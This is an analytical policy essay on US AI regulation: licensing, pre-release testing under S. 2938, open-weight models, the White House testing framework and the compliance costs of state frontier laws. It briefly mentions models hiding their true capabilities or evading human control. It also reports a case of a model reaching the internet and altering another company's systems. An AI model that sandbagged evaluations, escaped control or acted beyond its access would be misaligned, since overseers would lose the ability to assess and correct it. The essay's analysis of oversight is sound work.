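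On the podcast, Perault and McCune made clear that the firm opposes licensing. They called a licence to build software unprecedented, and Perault thought few people still wanted one. McCune compared licensing to nuclear power, saying that the United States had gained only two or three new plants in the fifty years since it set up its regulatory system, and stressed that nobody had intended this result. The comparison puts too much of the blame on regulation, because utilities also stopped ordering plants when construction costs soared and demand for electricity grew more slowly than they had expected. It also fits S. 2938 poorly, because the Energy Department, unlike a nuclear regulator, could not have refused approval. But a regulator can also do damage by taking too long, and the bill has nothing to prevent that.

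### Regulating use instead of development

a16z's alternative to such rules is to regulate how people use AI, not how companies build it. Perault (2025) argues in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* that governments have usually treated technology this way. No single law governs how companies build computers, but a person who commits a crime with one is liable for it. If someone attacks a neighbour with a hammer, the law punishes the attacker, not the hammer maker. Lawmakers also did not burden the technical protocols that carry internet traffic, web pages and email.

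Applied to AI, the principle would mean enforcing existing laws on fraud, civil rights, competition and unfair business practices against anyone who breaks them using an AI model. Perault proposes training prosecutors to handle such cases and helping agencies share information. He accepts new laws if evidence shows a risk and the benefits exceed the costs, including harm to competition. This approach appeals to startups because a company that harms nobody would not have to file forms or wait for permission.

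The examples prove less than Perault suggests. The United States does regulate how companies make medicines, aircraft and explosives, because a bad or misused product can kill many people before a court can act. Supporters of testing frontier models think the models belong in that group. Perault's comparison to hammers relies on the assumption that they do not, and he gives no reason for it.

The principle also doesn't fully describe what a16z opposes. In the podcast, Perault criticised a Colorado law that regulates use. It requires companies to work out whether they are using AI in a high-risk way and, if they are, to assess the likely effects in advance. He preferred an alternative that only confirmed that using AI to break the state's anti-discrimination law is illegal. The firm seems to prefer penalties after harm occurs to duties imposed beforehand. This approach is defensible for discrimination,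 where a court can compensate the victim and order the company to stop.

### Harm that a court cannot undo

The main objection is that prosecution cannot undo some harms, such as deaths in an epidemic that someone started with a model's help. The threat of prosecution may not deter such an attack either, because some terrorists expect to die and some attackers work for foreign governments.

Lawsuits against developers have a further limit, since a company cannot pay more than it has:

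largest share of the harm a victim can recover = company's assets ÷ total harm

If a model caused $10 billion of damage, a startup with $300 million could pay for only 3% of it. A company with $100 billion could pay for all of it, so it has more reason to be careful. Insurance might narrow the gap, if an insurer would sell the policy. This is a problem for Little Tech's argument, because liability after the fact is least effective against small developers. If a startup can build a model as dangerous as Google's, the case for testing it before release is stronger than the case for testing Google's.

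Perault was asked in the podcast whether a16z wants to deal with problems only after they occur, and he replied that "that is how our legal system is designed". He compared advance rules to gathering information about a person, predicting that they will commit a crime and acting against them before they do. He said that most people would find this invasive and that it often would not work.

The charge of invasiveness does not apply well to products. Unlike people, they have no right to be left alone until they break the law, and officials inspect many of them before sale. His doubt about whether prediction works is more serious, because a test may miss what a model will do once millions of people use it. Hawley and Blumenthal evidently saw this problem, since their bill lists "hiding its true capabilities" among the behaviours it wants officials to look for. An imperfect test would still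 catch some dangers, but it might also reassure people too much.

Perault also said that when he asks what existing law would miss, he gets few clear answers. One is loss of control, because criminal law usually requires that someone intended the harm or was reckless about it. He said existing law was a good place to start but "probably not where we end".

Martin Casado, a partner at a16z, argues that lawmakers should depart from existing rules only once they understand what AI adds to the risks of ordinary computer systems. He relies on the idea of marginal risk, which *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (Casado, 2024) defines as a new class of risk, brought by a new technology, that calls for a fundamental change in policy. His example is the early internet, which enabled worms that spread from computer to computer and left countries that depended heavily on computers more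 exposed than others.

Casado thought people feared AI far more than the evidence justified. People had called OpenAI's GPT-2 too dangerous to release, but by 2024 companies had offered much more powerful models for years with little effect on security threats. Deepfakes had not swung that year's presidential election either.

Marginal risk is a sensible standard because a model that repeats what anyone can find in a library adds little danger. SB 1047 excluded such information for the same reason. But the good record of weaker models is weak evidence about stronger ones, and by July 2026 even Microsoft's president accepted that Anthropic's models posed an urgent cybersecurity risk.

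Someone has to test a model before release to find out what it adds to existing risks, and the developer has the only copy. If the government is not allowed to require a test until it has evidence of danger, it may not get that evidence in time. S. 2938 was partly an attempt to solve this problem, since its stated purpose was to give Congress data for later decisions. Anyone who accepts Casado's standard therefore has a reason to support compulsory testing, but not necessarily a ban on release.

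The firm has not drawn that conclusion. In January 2026, a16z's *How Should AI Be Regulated* repeated that lawmakers should concentrate on harmful uses until they understand the marginal risks better. It added that rules on development are hard to define, easy to evade and soon out of date. S. 2938 is a good example of the definition problem because it does not define "substantially modifies."

### The December 2025 roadmap

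By then a16z had already accepted part of the case for testing. a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, which a16z released on December 17, 2025, does not mention S. 2938 but offers Congress a different plan. Its nine parts cover:

- punishing harmful uses of AI
- protecting children
- catastrophic cyber and national security risks
- transparency about models
- the division of work between Congress and the states
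- workers and students
- computing, data and energy
- research
- the government's own use of AI

On national security, the roadmap suggests that a technical federal office could identify, test and benchmark dangerous capabilities, such as helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or evading human control. The office would consult independent experts. Congress would also relax antitrust law where necessary so that AI companies could warn one another about criminals misusing their models.

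On transparency, a16z proposes a short list of "AI model facts", modelled on food nutrition labels. Developers of base models would disclose who built the model, its release date, the period its training data covers, its intended uses, the types of input and output it handles, the languages it supports, and its terms of use. Less powerful models would be exempt, and no developer would have to reveal weights or trade secrets.

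Congress would take the lead on rules for building models, while the states would enforce their laws against harmful uses. A new national institute could give startups access to computing power, data and evaluation tools, which might also make it cheaper for them to test their own models.

| Question | S. 2938 | a16z's roadmap |
|---|---|---|
| Would a federal office test models? | Yes, in the Energy Department | Yes, as one option |
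| Must developers take part? | Yes | The roadmap proposes no such duty |
| What must developers reveal? | Code, data, weights and design, to officials who ask | Basic facts, to the public |
| Can a developer release a model first? | No | Yes |
| Might licensing follow? | The secretary must recommend licensing requirements to Congress | The roadmap does not propose it |

Under both plans, the government should learn whether a model can help build a weapon or evade human control. The plans differ on whether a developer can refuse to help. If developers could refuse, the federal office could test only models that companies volunteered and those already on the market. It might then discover a dangerous ability only after the public had access to it. An open-weight model could not be withdrawn at that point, and S. 2938 counts publishing weights as deployment.

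None of the model facts concerns safety, so the list would not warn anyone of a catastrophic risk. A developer could publish the whole list without revealing that its model had given testers a recipe for nerve gas. Publishing it would cost a startup very little, since many developers publish such details anyway, and it might help customers choose a product.

The roadmap is also too confident in concluding that AI adds no net new cybersecurity risk because it helps attackers and defenders alike. AI could help both sides but help attackers more, for instance if it finds flaws faster than hospitals and power companies can repair them. A federal testing office would need to measure, among other things, whether that happens.

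Exempting "less powerful" models requires a way to measure power, which the roadmap does not provide. In *What Counts as an AI Startup*, Perault rejects thresholds based on computing or training cost and prefers ones based on a company's impact and market presence. Those would suit a consumer label, but they would not help officials choose which models to test before release, because a startup's first model has no customers or market presence at that point, however dangerous it may be.

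Congress could also combine the two plans by requiring developers to submit their largest models for testing but letting them choose when to release them. Such a law would produce the evidence that Casado asks for, and a startup would not have to spend its capital waiting for officials to finish. A company could still release a model that tests had found dangerous, as it could under S. 2938. But the bar in S. 2938 would give officials access to a model before the public, and so time to warn its likely targets, prepare defences or ask Congress for stronger powers.

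## Whether open-weight models can pass a test before release

A duty to shut down a dangerous model makes sense only if the developer still controls the model. The developer of an open-weight model gives up that control when it publishes the weights, so investors and startup groups argue that such duties ban open models in practice. They are right about several duties lawmakers have proposed. But the argument does not apply to a test before release, because the developer still has the only copy at that point.

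### Why an open-weight developer loses control

a16z's fullest version of the argument comes from Ramaswamy and Perault (2026), in *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, who warn lawmakers against "bans in disguise". Once the weights are public, the developer cannot recall the copies, see how people use them or switch them off, and a copy that someone has trained further may do things the developer never tested. One organisation may develop an open model, another run the hardware, a third offer the service and a fourth sell the finished product, so the developer may know nothing about the customer who causes harm.

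A company that sells access to a closed model can also pay for monitoring out of its fees, while the publisher of an open-weight model may earn nothing from the people who download it. The investors conclude that an open-weight developer could not meet a duty to shut a model down, monitor its users or answer for later versions, so it could obey the law only by not publishing the model.

Both sides largely accept the claims about control. The claim about money is weaker, because some publishers earn money from their models. Moonshot, a Chinese company that publishes its weights, also sells access through its own service. A company that has spent $100 million on training can probably afford to test the model once, even if it can't afford to watch every user for years.

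Ramaswamy and Perault's clearest example of a disguised ban is a law that requires developers to revoke a licence. Licences that meet the usual definition of open source are permanent, so a developer that used one could not comply. Some companies publish weights on stricter terms, however. Meta's Llama licence, for instance, lets Meta end the agreement if a user breaches its terms. Even then, the user's copy of the model would keep working, and Meta would have to find the user and sue.

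State borders cause a similar problem. An early version of New York's RAISE Act covered models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. A closed developer could refuse customers in New York, but an open-weight developer in Texas could not stop a New Yorker from running its model.

### The duties in SB 1047 and S. 2938

California's SB 1047 shows how much a bill's wording matters. Until August 2024, the bill required a developer to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of its model. Senator Wiener had said that this applied only to models in the developer's control, but Andreessen Horowitz correctly pointed out that the text attached that limit only to altered versions. Read literally, the bill required a developer to be able to switch off unaltered copies on other people's computers, which no open-weight developer could have done.

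Wiener's August amendments limited the shutdown duty to models the developer controlled. A company that published its weights would then have met the duty if it could stop its own training run and turn off its own servers.

The firm's other objections to the shutdown duty were weaker. It said developers could not know before training whether the bill would cover a model, but the thresholds were amounts of computing and money, which developers plan in advance. It also feared that hackers would exploit a "kill switch" built into a model. That fear is reasonable for a hidden mechanism in published weights, but a company that runs a model on its own servers can shut it down without building a switch into it.

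The final bill still imposed two duties that were difficult for open-weight developers. They had to protect against misuse and unsafe modification, and take "reasonable care" to make sure that people could trace a model's actions back to it. Ramaswamy and Perault cite Ben Brooks, then head of public policy at the open-weight developer Stability AI, who compared tracing a model's output to making a paper company monitor what its customers write. The comparison understates the risk, since a model, unlike paper, might help someone plan an attack. Reasonable care also does not require the impossible. But a developer would not have known what a court considered reasonable until somebody sued, and one with little revenue might have kept its weights private rather than risk a lawsuit.

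The Hawley–Blumenthal bill, S. 2938, is easier for an open-weight developer to obey. It counts publishing the weights as deployment, so the developer must first take part in federal testing, but it does not require the developer to monitor users or shut anything down afterwards. A company could join the programme, hand over its model, and publish the weights once officials finish testing.

The bill would still treat open-weight developers more harshly in two ways. A company that released a closed model too early could end the violation by cutting off access, but a company that had published its weights could not take them back. If a court treated the availability of copies as a continuing violation, the fine of at least $1 million a day might never stop. The bill also covers anyone who "substantially modifies" a model for commercial use, and open weights let far more companies do that.

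### What a test can check

A test before release can show what a model can do but cannot guarantee how people will use it, so other duties depend on the developer keeping control of the model after release.

| Task | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Find dangerous abilities before release | Possible | Possible |
| Remove dangerous material from the training data | Possible | Possible |
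| Watch for misuse | Possible | Only on the developer's own service |
| Correct a fault found later | The developer can update the model for every customer | The developer can publish a new version, but the old copies remain |
| Shut the model down | Possible | Only on computers that the developer controls |
| Prevent dangerous alterations | Mostly possible | Impossible after publication |

Developers train most models to refuse dangerous requests, and the developer of a closed model can add filters that block such requests. Testers can reasonably count these safeguards in a closed model's favour, but users can remove them from an open-weight model, so a useful test of an open-weight model has to measure what it can do without them.

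As a result, an open-weight model might fail a test that a closed model with the same abilities would pass. Testers would underestimate the danger of an open-weight model if they gave it credit for safeguards that anyone can remove. Ramaswamy and Perault, who ask lawmakers not to discriminate against open models, could fairly call this unequal treatment, but the difference follows from how the developer chose to release the model.

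### Developers that tested first

OpenAI ran such a test before it published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Sam Altman had postponed the release the month before to allow more safety testing, noting that nobody can pull weights back once they are out. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), by Eric Wallace, Olivia Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI, describes how they acted as a well-equipped attacker and made the larger model as dangerous as they could. They trained it on biology tasks, for which it could browse the web, and on hacking exercises.

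The altered model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged below its "high" level of danger in both fields. It might have slightly increased what people could do in biology compared with other open-weight models, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI used these results in deciding to publish.

This kind of test also addresses much of the concern about later versions. If a skilled team with plenty of computing power cannot make a model dangerous, a startup that adapts it to medical records is very unlikely to do so by accident. Lawmakers could require a single test of the original model and exempt small modifications. The result would become less reliable over time, because people will find better training methods and connect the model to better tools.

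A young company would find the test harder than OpenAI did, because few startups employ people who know how to train a model for biological or cyber attacks. A federal testing office like the one in a16z's December 2025 roadmap could do that work for them.

Developers can also reduce the danger before they release a model. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues removed material related to biological threats from several models' training text. The models kept their other abilities and resisted extensive further training on the missing subject much better than models given safeguards after training. But they could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in the prompt, as a search tool might. The models had only 6.9 billion parameters, and larger ones may be better at inferring the missing information.

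The most important recent case is Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced in October 2026. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, says Moonshot was unusually frank for a product launch about how it measured and reduced the model's ability to write working attack code. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data and that the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. The company's previous model had scored 33%.

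share of the increase removed = (90.5 − 81) ÷ (90.5 − 33) = 9.5 ÷ 57.5 ≈ 17%

So Moonshot removed about a sixth of the increase and left the rest in a model whose weights it promised to publish by November 4. That fraction is only a rough guide, because scores on one test are not proportional to real danger. Hacking ability may also be harder to remove than biology ability, because someone who can find and fix faults in ordinary software already has much of the skill needed to exploit them.

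Moonshot's example shows that open-weight developers can test their models and change them in response. It also shows the limits of letting the developer decide whether to publish. Moonshot chose the test and decided that 81% was low enough to publish. As Maier points out, nobody outside the company could check its figures while the weights were private.

### Irreversibility as a reason for stricter tests

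Investors treat the loss of control as a reason to spare open models from duties they cannot meet. Their critics see it as a reason to examine those models more carefully before release. The difference it makes is easy to estimate:

expected harm = chance that the test misses a danger × harm per day × days the model stays in use

Suppose a developer discovers that criminals are using its closed model and withdraws it after ten days. If it had published the weights, criminals might keep using their copies for two years, 73 times as long. To keep the expected harm the same, the test of the open-weight model would have to miss such a danger only 1/73 as often. This example exaggerates the gap, because potential victims improve their defences and the developer of a closed model may not notice misuse within ten days, but the gap would still be large under much milder assumptions.

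In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026), Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, argues for testing both open-weight and closed models. He reports that Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet through a testing contractor's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy sees this plan as no reason to test 1.2 less strictly. That is hard to dispute, because publishing a model's weights does not make it less likely to misbehave.

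He is less convincing about safeguards. He accepts that users can remove them from open models, but replies that people can also defeat the safeguards of closed models. They can, but the developer of a closed model can notice the attempt, fix the weakness and ban the user. The better answer is to test open models without their safeguards, as OpenAI did.

MacCarthy also wants the government to ban any model that fails. He argues that the ban could be enforced, though many people think it couldn't because copies spread around the world within minutes. Most users, he says, get models from platforms such as Hugging Face or run them on rented servers, and US law can reach those companies. The size of the newest models supports his argument, because few people have a machine at home that could hold them. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) describes Kimi K3.1 Pro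 as being in the 3-trillion-parameter class. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, its weights would take up about 1.5 terabytes, enough to fill the memory of ten high-end chips with 150 gigabytes each.

MacCarthy admits that a determined group could still rent computers abroad. Khawam (2026) likewise argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that the government can control published models only at certain chokepoints. A ban after publication would therefore do more to stop ordinary companies than foreign intelligence services. This is another reason to test a model while one company still holds the only copy.

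### The 2024 report and the 2026 letter

In 2024, the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) considered limiting the publication of model weights, staging their release to gradually wider groups, and requiring pre-approval, in which an agency must approve a model's licence before its developer publishes the weights. Supporters of restrictions told NTIA that limits on models trained on biological data, for example, might make it harder to design a biological weapon.

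In 2024, NTIA recommended against immediate restrictions on open-weight models. It proposed that the government collect evidence, watch for signs of danger and be ready to act. Much of its reasoning depended on marginal risk, meaning the risk that open-weight models add beyond that of closed models and other existing technology. Ramaswamy and Perault present the report as a turning point, and they are right that it rejected immediate limits. But NTIA also found too little evidence to rule out later restrictions, and it was judging models much weaker than today's.

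A test of marginal risk can miss danger that builds up when developers release models in quick succession. If each model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, every one may pass, even though the tenth is far more dangerous than the first. Testers can avoid this by also setting a fixed limit, such as a level of help with biological weapons that no released model may exceed.

Two years later, technology companies signed an open letter against a ban, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Nvidia published the letter, dated July 24, with 25 signers, including a16z, Y Combinator, the American Innovators Network, Meta and Microsoft. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) counted 235 signers by August 2 and read the letter as an attempt to prevent limits on open models. Fear of such limits had some basis, since there was a proposal to restrict American developers'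 open-weight releases, which Just Security criticised.

Google and OpenAI appear on the later list of signers on Microsoft's website, but Anthropic does not. The fact that two leading closed developers signed weakens the idea that incumbents as a group want to suppress open models. Many signers also have a financial interest in these models. Nvidia sells the chips that run them, and Microsoft rents computers to companies that use open models.

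The signers concede that published weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that altered versions are hard to trace. They answer that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that a few closed models would become single points of failure. They also compare open weights to open-source software, in which outsiders find faults that the developers missed. The comparison holds for accidental faults, which users want repaired, but not for dangerous abilities, because a criminal with an old copy has no reason to install an update that removes them.

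The letter opposes prohibition and "premature restrictions" on open models but does not reject testing. The signers praise openness because it allows rigorous evaluation, which a developer could welcome before publication as well as after. But they want protections tied to demonstrated harm, which would be risky for open models because nobody can reverse their release.

### Would limits push startups to Chinese models?

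The investors' main reply is that if the United States restricted open models, builders would use Chinese ones instead, and that American companies would lose influence over the technology others build on.

Ramaswamy and Perault give several figures to show that this is already happening. They write that 80% of developers who build with open-source tools use Chinese ones, but do not explain how this was measured. They also cite a study by a16z and OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many different models, in which Chinese open models reached 30% of usage in some weeks of 2025. They call this a share of "all AI usage", but OpenRouter's customers are not typical of AI users in general. More persuasively, people had downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models from Hugging Face more than 700 million times by January 2026, so Chinese open models are clearly popular even if their exact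 share is uncertain.

The evidence that American regulation caused this is much thinner. Ramaswamy and Perault say that early hostility to open models "likely" discouraged American developers. Yet Congress did not enact the 2023 licensing proposals, Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and NTIA recommended restraint. An export rule from the end of the Biden administration also exempted open-weight models, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. Ramaswamy and Perault themselves write that policy had begun to turn in favour of open models in 2024 and 2025, yet Chinese models still surged in popularity. American companies may have kept their weights private because selling access was more profitable.

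The forecast could still be right about future rules. A startup that wants to run its own model would have good reason to choose a Chinese one if American developers stopped publishing theirs. A 30-day review would have a much smaller effect, because older American models would remain available. The delay would matter most if a Chinese developer released a similar model during those weeks and startups built their products on it.

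A test that keeps an American model private because it is good at hacking protects the public less if a Chinese company has already published an equally capable one. But Chinese open models do not match American closed ones in every field. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports that K3 scored close to leading Western models on popular tests in July 2026, while an independent British test found its cyber abilities far behind theirs. So an American developer could not have used K3's general scores to justify publishing a dangerous hacking model.

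MacCarthy would apply the same safety rules to every model offered in the United States, including Chinese ones. On paper, this would remove the disadvantage for American developers, and he thinks it would give the government leverage in talks with China. But American officials could get a private copy of a Chinese model before release only if its developer agreed to send one.

### The federal exemption

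On August 4, 2026, the White House showed AI companies a voluntary framework for government testing of new models before release. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework covered only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. It also states that nothing in it should restrict open models after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*.

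MacCarthy credits the exemption partly to a campaign by Nvidia and a new group called the Little Tech Association. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had met President Trump and two cabinet members the week before. The timing fits MacCarthy's explanation but does not prove it. Kyle Chan of Brookings told Axios that the administration seemed more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly than of Chinese competition.

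The exemption gives developers an incentive to publish their models' weights, which nobody can undo, because doing so avoids the government review they would face if they kept control of the model. It could also help Chinese open-source developers, which investors worry about, according to Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former adviser in the Biden White House. The lobbyist Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy replied that a voluntary testing programme was never the right tool for Chinese models, and that the government was dealing with access to them separately. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the government had considered placing Chinese developers on the Entity List, which restricts trade with named foreign companies, but had not done so by mid-October.

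Officials began to reconsider the exemption almost at once. Mitchell's sources said officials told companies at the August 4 meeting that they might add open models later. Nine days afterwards, WIRED reported that the change was almost certain. 凤凰网's *消息称白宫态度转变拟扩大AI监管，开放模型也将被纳入* (2026), a Chinese summary of WIRED's report, reports that officials expected to include open models within months, once those models matched Anthropic's Mythos-class models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

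One reason was security, and another was that the exemption might hurt the exempt developers. If only closed models could get official approval, business customers might distrust open ones even when they were cheaper, and American companies would then have less reason to publish open models. Economists found a similar benefit of testing in the market for coronary stents. But the officials also recognised that a mandatory test of up to 30 days could slow development.

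Adding open models would be easier to defend if their developers knew the rules. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House left most open-source developers out of the preview, so they could not prepare as Google, Anthropic and OpenAI could. The government had still not published the framework on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed the models it covers as one of the things still unclear. Officials had not announced the extension to open models by then either, and open-weight developers had no published standard for whether their next model needed a test.

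## What state frontier AI laws cost the companies they cover

The White House framework is voluntary, but three states now have binding laws on frontier models. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, New York settled the final text of its RAISE Act in March 2026, and Illinois passed a similar law that July. These laws are the closest thing to a test of the investors' claim that startups can't afford to comply with safety rules. None of them requires a licence or official approval of a model, so they test the investors' argument about paperwork and staff time but not their argument about delay.

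State frontier AI laws appear to cost the companies they cover little. Most of the alarming cost figures in the debate come from laws on other subjects, such as privacy, which apply to far more businesses.

### What the three laws require

All three laws apply to a "frontier developer", a company that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 FLOPs. The heavier duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", which, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

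According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a frontier developer of any size must publish a short report before or when it releases a new model. The report must include the company's website and a way to contact it, along with the model's release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses and any restrictions on use. The developer must also report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office within 15 days, and alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk. It may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk, and the law protects safety staff who report dangers.

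A large developer must also write, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage, and must review the plan every year. The law sets no safety standard of its own. With each new model, the developer must report a summary of its risk assessments and how far outside evaluators took part. Companies that already publish a system card, a document describing a new model and its tests, can include the report there. About every three months, the developer must also send the state a summary of the risks from models it uses internally.

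The short report closely resembles the "AI model facts" that a16z proposed for the whole country three months after SB 53 became law. Therefore, for a covered startup with less than $500 million in revenue, SB 53 goes beyond a16z's proposal mainly in its rules on incidents, honesty and whistleblowers.

New York and Illinois copied most of this, with the differences below.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
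|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit of large developers | No | No | From 2028 |
| Largest penalty for a first violation | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Largest penalty for a later violation | $1 million | $3 million | $3 million |

The penalties are far lower than those in SB 1047, which would have let a court fine the developer of even the cheapest covered model $10 million for a first violation. But a large developer can be fined for breaking its own safety plan, which gives it a reason to promise less in that plan.

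Illinois's annual audit is the most demanding duty in any of the three laws. Each year, a large developer must hire an independent auditor and show it everything reasonably necessary, including the unredacted versions of published documents, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. A company that becomes a large developer after 2027 gets 90 days before this duty begins. Illinois also charges fees and assessments, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

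An earlier version of California's SB 53 would also have required audits, starting in 2030. To meet opponents' concerns, the legislature removed the audits, raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Anthropic supported the bill, and two technology industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it.

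### The fight over the RAISE Act

a16z, Y Combinator and their joint group, the American Innovators Network, opposed New York's RAISE Act. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* found that one industry campaign group had spent at least $300,000 fighting AI regulation in the state that year.

The legislature's version covered developers based on how much they spent on computing. Matt Perault of a16z rightly objected to the drafting of some bills of this kind, which set a total of $100 million without saying over how many years. A startup that spent $20 million a year on training would reach that total in five years while remaining far smaller than Google.

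The firm also argued that such laws might be unconstitutional. In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) wrote that many state bills, including proposals in California and New York, impose out-of-state costs that "far outweigh local benefits". Their argument relied on a doctrine that lets courts strike down a state law if its burden on interstate trade is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits.

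Alex Bores, the Assembly member who sponsored the act, answered in *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom* that a company whose rivals skip safety steps and release first will feel pressure to skip them too, and that a minimum standard for all companies relieves this pressure. He points to New York's cybersecurity rules as a precedent. On this view, a shared rule can leave a careful company better off than no rule, because the company already does the safety work and its rivals would have to do it too.

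Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on December 19, 2025, on the condition that lawmakers amend it. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) reports that they agreed to replace the spending test with California's $500 million revenue test. The amendments also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later violations, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

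The new test helped startups more than anything else in the campaign did. A company that has spent $100 million on training but has few customers now has only the lighter duties. The lower penalties helped Google and OpenAI as much as they helped startups. The investors may deserve some of the credit, but Hochul also had California's new law to copy, and Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes New York's law as closely tracking it.

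The dispute moved into an election when Bores ran for Congress. Six days before the Democratic primary of June 23, *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) reported that Leading the Future, a super PAC whose donors include Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had spent $7.6 million against him. Groups partly funded by Anthropic had spent more than $10 million to support him, and Chris Larsen, an investor in Anthropic, had pledged another $3.5 million. Leading the Future says it favours regulation but wants Congress to take the lead. The donors were not split between Little Tech and incumbents, since an a16z founder and OpenAI's president helped fund the opposition to Bores, while Anthropic, another frontier developer, helped fund his support.

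### What the published figures count

California's official estimates cover the state's own costs, not what companies would spend. The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), which analyzes the bill's July 2025 version, reports that the Department of Justice expected to spend $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that on eight staff and outside consultants. Planning a public computing cluster, a separate part of the bill, would cost another $2.5 million.

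Supporters of the bill instead pointed to the size of the companies, telling the California Legislature that covered developers were spending hundreds of millions of dollars to train their most advanced models. The bill's cost to developers can be compared with that spending, but the figure is not an estimate of the cost.

In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, Will Rinehart (2025) of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, asked ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers and estimate how many hours companies would need to comply with two sets of rules. One was an amendment to California's privacy law. The other, which is closer to the state laws, was a proposed federal rule that would have required developers of the most powerful models to report to the Commerce Department.

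The government had estimated that complying with the federal rule would take a company 333 hours. For the first year, AEI reports estimates of 280 hours from ChatGPT, 380 from Grok and 1,140 from Claude. Rinehart concludes that the chatbots consistently predicted much higher costs than officials did, but ChatGPT's first-year figure is below the official one and Grok's is only 14% above it. The conclusion holds better for later years, when all three chatbots' estimates were much higher than the official ones. The method is also weak, because chatbots have no experience running a compliance department and their answers depend heavily on how the question describes the company. Rinehart calls the estimates imperfect.

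AEI's *Why New York's new AI legislation is problematic* applies a similar method to the RAISE Act. It warns that supporters of safety laws tend to play down compliance costs. The warning is fair, since neither the official analysis of SB 53 nor the statement from the bill's supporters included a cost figure.

Critics of state AI laws also cite figures from other fields:

- Rinehart (2025), in *The hidden price tag of California's AI oversight bill*, used four chatbots to estimate that a company might spend $2 million to $6 million over ten years on AB 1018. That bill concerned automated decisions about people and had nothing to do with frontier models.
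- Crenshaw, writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, gives nearly $16,000 a year for a small business in California. The figure comes from privacy and cybersecurity rules.
- Fortune's *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026), an opinion article, reports that PerceptIn, a self-driving vehicle company, spent more than $344,000 on compliance for each deployment project before it went out of business. That was more than twice what it spent on research and development, but no frontier AI law caused it.

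The European Commission's 2021 cost study for the EU's AI Act is not a closer match, because it predates the act's rules on general-purpose models.

Even the borrowed figures are small compared with the cost of a frontier model. The table uses an assumed rate of $200 per hour of work and compares each cost with that of a 10^26 FLOP training run at $2 per chip-hour and with a small startup's yearly budget.

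| Figure | Cost | Share of a $139 million training run | Share of a $5 million budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal reporting rule, official estimate | $67,000 | 0.05% | 1.3% |
| Federal reporting rule, highest chatbot estimate | $228,000 | 0.16% | 4.6% |
| PerceptIn, one project | $344,000 | 0.25% | 6.9% |
| AB 1018, highest estimate for one year | $600,000 | 0.43% | 12% |

The costs in the last column would hurt a startup with $5 million, but such a startup cannot train a model large enough for the state laws to cover. A startup that spends $20 million a month spends $228,000 in about eight hours. If it paid outside lawyers $1,000 an hour for all 1,140 hours, the bill would be $1.14 million, or 0.8% of the cost of the training run.

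The federal rule only required reports, so these figures are too low for a large developer, which must also maintain a safety plan and follow it. Suppose such a company hired as many people as California's Department of Justice planned to, at the same cost:

$2 million ÷ $500 million = 0.4% of revenue

Engineers cost more than state employees, and an Illinois audit would add to the total. But even if the work cost five times as much, it would equal 2% of the revenue of the smallest company in this category. That could still matter to a company that is losing money. The calculation also leaves out the cost of carrying out the plan, which might be large if a developer delays a model because its own tests went badly, though supporters of the laws would say the plan is meant to cause such delays.

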